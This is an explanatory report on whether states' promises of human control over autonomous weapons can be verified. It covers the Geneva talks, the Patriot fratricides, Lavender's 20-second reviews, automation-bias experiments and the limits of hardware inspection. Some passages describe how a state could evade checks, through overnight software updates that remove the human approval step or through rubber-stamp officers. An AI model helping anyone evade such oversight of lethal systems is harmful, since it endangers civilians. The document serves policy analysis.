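# Verifying that weapons software and command systems keep a human decision point

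## What states have promised about human control, and what it would mean to verify it

An armed drone can carry software for two ways of attacking. In the first, the drone sends video to an operator on the ground, who picks a target and gives the command to strike. In the second, the drone itself compares its camera images with stored descriptions of targets, such as the outline of a tank, and strikes when it finds a match. The hardware is the same in both cases. Only a software setting differs, and a technician with the right access could change it in seconds, perhaps on a thousand drones at once through an update. An observer watching the drone fly past could not tell which setting it had.

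Many governments say that humans will keep control over weapons like this one, and some have made a similar pledge about launching nuclear weapons. Verifying such a promise means finding out from outside whether a government keeps it. Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can count or measure, such as missiles or stocks of chemicals. A promise about human control concerns settings, procedures and a person's decision. Armed forces keep the settings and procedures secret, and the decision leaves no trace unless somebody records it.

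### Who or what decides to attack

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or one defined group of targets. A drone that fires a missile at a truck carries out one engagement, and so does a drone that attacks a column of trucks picked out by a commander. The group must be defined because, if "any armoured vehicle in this valley" counted as a group, a single approval on Monday could cover every attack until Friday.

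A human decision point is a step in using a weapon that cannot be passed until a person decides to proceed. A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed and attacks only when a human operator commands it, so every attack passes through a human decision point. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone with two settings works as a remotely operated weapon in one setting and as an autonomous weapon in the other.

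Military writers often describe the same difference by the human's place relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervising person calls it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. A supervisor on the loop is not a human decision point, because the attack happens if the supervisor does nothing. An outside observer also can't tell from the inaction whether the supervisor studied the target carefully, was looking at another screen or had lost the radio link.

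The US Department of Defense counts supervised weapons of this kind as autonomous because its Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) applies the term to any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), a University of Exeter working paper that compares official definitions, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

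Target selection is the most important element of these definitions. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, treats it as the core of what makes a weapon autonomous. By that measure, a missile that flies to a target a pilot has chosen is not autonomous, and neither is a program that recommends targets but leaves the choice to an officer.

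### What would count as verification

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping a commitment. Software engineers use the word for checking that a program meets its specification. A drone could pass that check and still fly with its human decision point switched off, if the specification allows both settings.

Nobody in arms control expects verification to catch every violation. In 1988, Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles and later advised President Reagan, gave the US Senate a more modest standard during its hearings on the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He said verification is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Verification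 that missed one hidden missile would still meet that standard, but verification that missed two hundred might not.

Nitze's standard suited missiles because a secret missile force takes years to build. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors could also watch the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and check what came out. Inspectors have no comparable checkpoint for software updates. An update could let a fleet of drones act without waiting for its operators' approval overnight, and another could restore that step before inspectors arrived. That would leave little chance of detecting the violation "in time", as Nitze's standard requires.

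The term "militarily significant" is also awkward, because people would disagree about which violations qualify. A general who fears losing a war to faster, unsupervised drones will worry about a change across the whole fleet, but could probably tolerate a few isolated cases. Someone concerned with the law of war, or with the people being targeted, will want to know about each engagement. They would design different systems of checks, and it is not clear that one system could serve both.

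The second aim of verification, deterring cheating, is easier to meet. A government that expects to be caught and punished has a reason to keep its word, even if the discovery would come too late to stop the attack. Even a small chance of detection adds up over repeated violations. Suppose an outside body examines one engagement in twenty, chosen at random, and that an examination always exposes a missing human decision. A state that cuts out the human in 50 engagements would have about a 92% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The calculation is simple, but whether an examination would expose anything at all is much less certain, and depends on what records exist and who made them.

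### Two tools from cryptography

Technical proposals for such checks lean heavily on two inventions that banks and software companies already use every day.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. For example, a drone's settings file might hold a single character, which is 0 if the drone must wait for its operator and 1 if it need not. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns the 0 into a 64-character code beginning 5feceb66 and the 1 into one beginning 6b86b273. A state could deposit the code with a treaty organization, an international body that would hold hashes, carry out inspections and examine records. An inspector who later computed a different code from the file on the drone would know that the file had changed. Anyone could discover the contents of a file this short by hashing both possibilities and seeing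 which one matches, so in practice the state would pad the file with secret random characters.

A digital signature is a code showing that a particular secret key was used to sign a particular message. The signer keeps that key secret and publishes a matching one. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used system, the secret key is 7, the public key is 3, and both work with remainders after division by 33. Suppose the message "strike approved, target 12" has the hash 4, a number computed from its text. The commander computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. This is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the same as the hash. If somebody changes the message so that its hash becomes 9, the two numbers no longer match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret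 key from the public one. A valid signature proves only that some person or program was able to use the secret key.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. They first agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. Outside the CCW, governments have also endorsed voluntary declarations at a series of summits.

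In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies in full to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Commanders must keep the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and states must check new weapons for legality. One principle covers protection against hacking and theft. The principles do not specify what form human involvement should take or give states a way to find out what other states are doing.

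By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a much fuller text. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) is a draft of "elements" that could one day go into some kind of instrument. Under this draft, the use of these weapons requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, and that somebody can deactivate it in time.

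Some of these would be fairly easy to check, at least in principle. An inspector could read a maximum number of engagements, or the corners of a permitted area, from a settings file. But the draft doesn't provide for inspectors. States review their own weapons for legality, and review them again after changes that significantly affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets. The experts encouraged states to exchange practices on these reviews voluntarily, with national security in mind. For incidents that may break the law of war, states must have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and follow-up. The state whose weapon made the attack therefore investigates it, and the draft doesn't require that state to show the findings to anyone abroad.

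UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. The official adoption date is 4 September, but the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed that they "stop the clock".

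### The final wording, and the drone with two settings

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, quotes the adopted definition from paragraph 25. Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

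Whether the drone with two settings counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the words "is capable of". Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood them, and an automatic United Nations transcript preserves the statement. The system's intended purpose and primary function do not count: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." On a plain reading, then, the drone is an autonomous weapon all the time, even when it is waiting for its operator.

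This definition helps verification because a state could not take the drone out of the category by promising to leave the setting alone, and nobody would have to prove what the setting was on a given day to determine which rules apply. But a state may still own and use weapons in this category as long as it complies with humanitarian law, with human judgement and control as a means of complying. The definition can therefore show that the drone is covered, but not whether a person decided on a particular attack.

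The chair also addressed the example of the valley full of armoured vehicles. According to the understanding the chair read out, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects belong to it and attacks them, the system still counts as autonomous. This definition rules out the most convenient way to stretch one approval over many attacks, but to verify compliance, an outsider would still need to know what the people in the command post had actually specified.

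Aurel Sari's post on *EJIL: Talk!* identifies a deeper difficulty for anyone hoping to inspect these weapons. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts designed to work together, such as a launcher and its missile. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one node may find the target today and a different one tomorrow. Sari points out that the combination making up the weapon can therefore change with the circumstances, and that people cannot necessarily determine it in advance. An inspector could open up a drone and find nothing that selects targets, because a server elsewhere does the selecting.

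### What the experts took out

On the way to consensus, the experts also removed some provisions that bear directly on verification. The December draft had a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session of 3 September, the chair explains that the paragraph was removed because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. The drafting concern was reasonable, but the paragraph dealt with factories, stockpiles and shipments, which arms inspectors know how to examine. The remaining text is mostly about how states use these weapons, which is far harder to observe from outside.

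Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Traceability, the important one for verification, broadly means that someone can reconstruct afterwards how a system came to do what it did, including what data it had, what it computed and who gave which commands.

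None of those four words appears in the December 2025 draft, so the experts must have added them in 2026 and then removed them. They may have removed them very late. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, Armenia's delegate was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability in the chair's newest version, according to the United Nations transcript. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

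The lost reference to traceability would have given governments a common reason to build weapons that keep such records, and an examiner who arrives after an attack can do very little if the weapon stored nothing. It would not have given outsiders access to the records, however, so a state could have kept perfect records and locked them in a ministry.

Hours before the adoption, the delegate of Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, told the meeting that nobody should read the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Source code, the program as its engineers write it, is the most direct evidence of what a setting does. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate added that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's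 use. This was Turkey's own understanding, and other states did not have to share it. In any case, the experts had not written any duty to share code into the report.

When the chair presented the finished report to the preparatory meeting, the summary covered the definition, the application of humanitarian law, the requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. It did not mention inspection, exchange of records or a body to receive complaints.

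### The decision of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, which made them a majority of the parties, but the conference needed consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last night from the perspective of a treaty supporter. The proposal had begun as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. It became a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included the verb "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they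 were gone.

The parties adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Under the new mandate, a government could still propose inspections or a duty to keep records during those two years, but every party would have to agree to them. Turkey has already stated its view on source code. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September meeting that human control matters for compliance with the law and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

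## What counts as a human decision

"A human will decide" can mean several things, some much easier to prove than others. Suppose a drone destroys a truck, and the government that owns the drone later produces a record with the word "approve" at 14:02. An examiner might want to establish any of the five claims below, each of which assumes the ones above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a machine record can contribute |
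|---|---|---|
| The weapon received a command to attack | A command with a time on it, earlier than the shot | Everything, if nobody has altered the record |
| A human gave the command | Signs that a person, and not a program, operated the control | Some support, from a physical switch or fingerprint reader |
| An authorized human gave it | A digital signature that matches a list of commanders and their powers | Most of it, unless the commander lent or lost the key |
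| That person had enough information and time | What was on the screen, for how long, and a standard for "enough" | The facts, but not the standard |
| That person exercised judgement and could have refused | Refusal rates, tests, training, interviews, the fate of people who refused | Indirect signs only |

A command does not prove that a person gave it. A program with access to the commander's key can sign and send "approve" just as a person can. A physical switch makes this harder, but the switch is wired to a state-owned computer, which could produce the same signal with nobody in the room.

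Whether an officer has "enough information and time" depends on the task. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that a tank is the same one the officer has followed for an hour, but far too little to work out whether a stranger belongs to an armed group. An engagement log can show that a picture stayed on the screen for twenty seconds, but judging whether that was enough requires someone to specify what the officer needed to find out.

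A log can show that the software offered a "refuse" button, but not whether an officer who pressed it would have lost their post.

### A command that nobody meant as an order to fire

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

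The crew that hit the Tornado believed they were firing in self-defence at a missile built to destroy air-defence systems. They acted on the computer's recommendation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. On that account, people made the decision but based it on a machine's mistake.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes the F-18 case in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. This was an improvised human decision point, since nothing could fire until somebody ordered the launchers back to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers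 to ready", intending only to prepare to fire. The director did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

A complete and accurate record of this event would show an authorized human giving a command, followed by a launch. An examiner who relied on that record alone would conclude that a human had decided to fire. Better design could have made some of the director's intent clear from the record, for example through a separate control that only means "fire" and names the target. Without such a control, the examiner has to find out what the director thought the order would do.

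The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned in training to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but they made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count. A crew could therefore watch the software handle thousands of aircraft correctly and have good reason to trust it, even though it was much less reliable when it fired.

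American rules already required "positive human control" over such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If that is right, an examiner may learn more about the crew's judgement from training records than from the log of any single engagement.

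### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war and was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to +972 Magazine's *Lavender*. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source, quoted in the extract published as Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), called the human role a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

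At about 20 seconds per name, one officer working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in 26 days, whereas spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years. Checking that the target is male would also miss most of the errors, because a man the system had wrongly marked would pass the check.

The investigation rests on six unnamed intelligence sources, and the Israeli military disputes it. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports the military's reply that Lavender is "simply a database" and that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and says the real issue is what happens between the machine's list and the strike. Even when a rule requires independent examination, a tired officer can spend just 20 seconds on a target. Outsiders don't have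 the records to settle the dispute.

If examiners had the approval records, an officer who approves everything would be one of the easier problems to detect. Suppose the machine is wrong about one target in ten and an officer approves 200 in a row. The chance that all 200 were correct is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion, so the officer almost certainly let errors through. But if the machine is wrong only once in a hundred and the officer approves 50 in a row, there is a 61% chance that all 50 were correct, so the perfect record is very little evidence of a problem. Examiners therefore need to know the machine's error rate, which the state itself may not know. A state that expected this test could also defeat it by telling its officers to refuse one target in ten at random.

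A test that uses planted errors would be harder to fake. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them, and a military could similarly put false targets into exercises. Planting them during real operations would be reckless, so the results would only show how officers behave when no lives are at stake.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests three likely reasons for such shallow review: automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny), pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Quotas and shift rosters show evidence of pressure and fatigue but not of automation bias, which researchers can measure in experiments.

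### How readily people give way

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several American allies in Europe and Asia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft and its features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in training, and they made some suggestions deliberately wrong.

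Participants who received a suggestion changed their answer 23% of the time, but only a suggestion that contradicted their first answer gave them a reason to switch. If right and wrong suggestions were equally common, as the design implies, about half of them contradicted the first answer. Assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the suggestion had confirmed, people switched in nearly half of the cases where the suggestion disagreed with them.

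People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch after an AI suggestion. Their estimated chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar people and 22% for the most familiar. People who got every practice round right followed the AI less often (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%).

The participants were members of the public, so these numbers are not error rates for military officers. Switching was often sensible, because participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and many of them had little reason to trust their own judgement. The experiment shows that people who are unsure and short of time defer a lot, to human analysts as well as to machines.

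Participants committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, and this feature of the design could be useful to a verifier. A weapon's control station could likewise store the officer's own identification of a target before showing the machine's. In the Lavender process, as the sources describe it, the officer started from the machine's answer.

People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight because they overrated their own information. The best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to humans. An army that copied this policy might make fewer mistakes, but it would remove the human decision point from every case where the AI was confident.

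### Human review in the Iran war

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war against Iran, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, AI-supported software for intelligence and command. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind it may be unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September.

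A command that approves a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, may still be reviewing each one carefully. Ten minutes on each target adds up to 167 hours of work, which 21 officers could do in one eight-hour shift, and planners may have studied many of the first day's targets long before the war. The pace is evidence of approval without real review only if an examiner also knows how many people reviewed the targets and how long they took.

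The strike on a primary school in Minab shows how little outsiders can establish even about a single attack. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October the retired US general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. If Petraeus is right, a human gave the command, which is the second claim in the table. That still wouldn't establish whether this person had seen a recent picture of the building, or how long they had looked at it.

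Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early US use of AI in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, although the timing alone does not show that the technology was the cause. The finding is relevant because defenders of AI targeting might argue that accuracy matters more than the minutes an officer spends on each case.

### Approval given in advance

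In all these cases, someone at least had the chance to approve a particular target. The next three examples separate that approval from the attack in different ways.

At six in the morning, a commander approves the bombing of a building that houses an enemy headquarters. The enemy moves out at noon, and the aircraft arrives at two. The commander chose a specific target and may have studied it for an hour, but the information was out of date by the time the aircraft arrived. Sari notes in the Exeter working paper that the British military manual gives this kind of example when it tells forces to review their target lists constantly. Machine records are fairly useful in this case because they can show the age of the approval and the time of the latest picture. An examiner would then ask whether anybody checked the target again before the bomb fell.

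A commander might watch a column of twelve trucks on video and approve an attack on all of them as one engagement. If a thirteenth vehicle then joins the column and the weapon hits it too, nobody decided to attack it. A record of the approved positions and the actual strikes would show the unapproved strike.

The hardest case is when a person approves an area and a period of time. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars, flies to an area its operators have chosen and circles there, searching for radar signals. It compares any signals it detects with a stored library of hostile systems and dives onto a match. Its operators do not need to know beforehand where any radar is.

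Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. With the Harpy, operators can complete only the legal part before launch, and they complete it for hostile radars as a category. The machine carries out the other three parts, wholly or partly. Operators also cannot properly weigh the expected harm to civilians before launch, because that depends on whether the particular radar stands in a desert, say, or next to a block of flats.

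The Harpy at least recognizes its targets by the signal that makes them hostile radars. Sari contrasts it with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided munition that recognizes targets by their learned appearance. A pilot normally assigns each SPICE-250 its own target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle, ranks the ones it finds and divides its attacks among them. This version would select targets by their appearance instead of the features that matter legally, so it could misidentify a lorry as a rocket launcher because of its shape.

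Good evidence about a Harpy launch might establish all five claims about the decision to send the weapon into the area, but it could not establish even that a human commanded the strike on a particular radar. A state that calls the launch "the human decision" is describing the launch truthfully but leaving out the decision to strike that radar.

### How much judgement to require

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who drew up compliance measures for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2013, take the strict view that a commander must judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. This requirement would rule out the Lavender process as its critics describe it. It would also be hard to apply to Patriot in either mode, because the operator cannot see a distant missile directly and relies on a track that software has calculated from radar echoes. A strict rule would have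 to specify where sensing stops and assessment begins.

Several states hold that setting a mission's limits in advance is enough. The chair's summary of the 2026 talks in Geneva, which Sari cites, recorded broad recognition that compliance with the law does not necessarily require direct human control at every stage. On this view, the Harpy's operators exercise control when they choose the area, the time and the library of signals.

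The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that works to uphold the laws of war, takes a position between these. It accepts that machines may do technical tasks but insists that humans judge whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make that judgement when they activate the weapon, for every strike that could follow. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on targets, areas and durations, because nobody could foresee every possible strike by a weapon that roams freely for a week.

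Sari thinks this position is unstable. The duty concerns the specific object under attack, but when the weapon is activated there is no specific object to judge. Either every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim, or machines may perform part of the legal assessment. Sari accepts the second option. The law requires attackers to do "everything feasible", so if people can verify the target better than the machine, they generally must. If waiting for a person to do so would destroy the military advantage, a sufficiently capable machine may do all four parts.

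This reading of the law is plausible, but it would make an examiner's work much harder. Whether the law required a human decision would depend on how rushed the battle was. A log without any human approval would not prove a violation, because the state could always reply that there had been no time.

States can also lower the standard through their definitions. British doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that this definition was apparently designed for a political aim. A Harpy would not count as autonomous under it, because a Harpy cannot understand intent. Newer British doctrine has softened the wording.

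States also have an incentive to keep a human who makes no real decision. Some delegations in Geneva objected to counting a weapon as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets without a human, because a state can avoid that category by adding an officer who approves every machine recommendation. Sari calls this a valid concern.

The easiest standards to verify are those that require the least of the human. Inspectors can check a mission's limits in a settings file, but Gubrud and Altmann's rule depends on what a commander was thinking. A workable compromise might require an officer to approve each engagement separately and to enter their own identification of the target before seeing the machine's. An engagement log could record whether the officer's identification came first, though a tired officer could still enter a guess.

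## Why inspecting a weapon does not show whether a human decides

Suppose states settled for a modest standard: before each attack, a weapon must receive a command from a person. An inspector enters a hangar, finds the drone with two settings, and gets a week to examine it. Even then, the inspector could not certify that the drone will wait for its operator next month. The argument goes like this:

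1. The same hardware can attack in either mode.
2. The difference between the modes lies in code, in a setting or in an order to the crew.
3. Armed forces will not let foreign inspectors read their code or their orders.
4. Even if they did, a technician could load different code the next day, and a commander could give a different order.
5. An inspection therefore cannot confirm in advance that the weapon will wait for a human.

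Supporters and opponents of a treaty both accept most of this. Altmann (2024), who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, makes nearly the same argument in *Verification Is Possible* and concedes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and security, opposed a ban. In 2021 it judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". According to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, foreign inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside the weapons, and states would refuse because revealing it would endanger their security. States are wary of short-notice inspections even where they have agreed to them. *Verifying International Agreements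 on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but nobody has ever carried one out.

The commission urged the US government to develop technical means of verification, but concluded that a treaty would be impractical. Altmann disagrees and proposes checking attacks afterwards, using records that armed forces seal at the time.

The commission needs a further assumption to get from "unverifiable" to "impractical", because states often sign agreements that nobody checks. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026). Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect despite the lack of compliance measures. But neither weapon would decide a war, and states have notoriously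 violated the ban on biological weapons, which also lacks formal verification. A secret fleet of autonomous drones could give a state a much larger advantage than expanding bullets, so governments have more reason to ask for proof of compliance.

The commission's judgement still holds for inspections. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI systems.

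Much of the newer technical work on verifying AI agreements, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), concerns the development of large models in data centres. A data centre holds thousands of expensive chips and can use as much electricity as a town, whereas a drone's computer fits in a pocket. For weapons, *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), briefly outlined challenges and possible solutions for policymakers but did not try to design a verification regime. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) went further and worked out several ways to inspect systems such as military drones.

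### Telling the modes apart by their hardware

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to inspect. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns or missile mounts under the wings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, by Altmann's estimate, and they will not give them up soon. An inspector would therefore need to find some hardware that autonomous drones have and remotely operated ones lack, or the reverse.

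Mittelsteadt suggests looking for AI chips. A program that recognizes objects in video does a huge number of simple multiplications. An AI chip speeds this up by doing many of them at once, using less precise numbers and keeping its memory close by. If the part of a drone that releases the weapon contains no such chip and isn't connected to one, AI probably does not control the release. The inspector sees only circuit boards, so the state reveals less than it would by showing its code. The approach looked promising in 2021, partly because McKinsey expected specialized chips to make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years.

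Mittelsteadt also warned that an ordinary processor might be enough for a small drone, and a rough calculation supports this. YOLO11n, a small, freely available program that finds objects in pictures, needs about 6.5 billion arithmetic operations per picture, or 65 billion a second at ten pictures a second. The general-purpose processor in the Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card, can theoretically perform up to roughly 150 billion a second. It would run slower than that in practice but still have capacity to spare. A drone with this computer could recognize vehicles without containing anything an inspector would call an AI chip.

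Finding an AI chip in a drone proves little about whether a human decides when it attacks. By 2025, many cheap processors for phones, cameras and hobby boards had a built-in section for AI calculations. A remotely operated drone might also use one to avoid trees or to find its way when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Suppose that 90% of drones able to attack by themselves contain an AI chip, and so do 70% of drones that cannot. An inspector who initially sees a 50% chance that a drone can attack by itself should raise that only to 56% after finding a chip (0.9 ÷ 1.6). Finding no chip should lower it to 25%, which is more useful but still far from proof.

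The chip test works better on large, fast aircraft, which need quick processing to act alone. Mittelsteadt recommends using it first, to decide which systems to examine more closely.

A missing communications link is another possible sign of autonomy. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reasons that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably meant to act alone. This reasoning is sound if the inspector looks for every kind of link. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine send video and receive commands through a thin trailing optical fibre, because nobody can jam it. An inspector who searched only for a radio would wrongly classify such a drone as autonomous.

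As Gubrud notes, a weapon with a radio link can still be autonomous. The drone with two settings has a radio in both. Conversely, a person may have chosen the target of a drone that has no link when it strikes. With some remotely operated drones, the operator marks a target on the screen, jamming cuts the radio, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

The two hardware tests also interfere with each other. A drone without an AI chip needs a link to receive its commands, but a program on a distant server could be sending them. Inspectors would have to trace the link to the command post and begin a new inspection there. Armies do open up enemy drones that crash on their side of the front, but only after those drones have flown.

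Inspectors could learn more from hardware if engineers built the difference between human and automatic release into it. For example, the circuit that releases a drone's missile could connect only to a simple command receiver, with no wire to the computer that analyses video. An inspector could check this separation, called an air gap, by tracing the wires. To cheat with a thousand drones, an army would have to open and rewire each one. At two hours per drone, that would take 2,000 hours and, unlike a software update, leave physical traces. But a small drone may use one computer for flying, aiming and releasing. A drone that attacks by crashing into its target has no release circuit, so engineers could isolate only its detonator.

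### Opening one part of the weapon

Mittelsteadt argues that an inspector only needs to know which of a drone's subsystems, such as navigation, communication, fuel and firing, can command the weapon. People who consider inspection hopeless usually assume instead that the inspector must read all of a weapon's software, since an AI program could hide in any part left unread.

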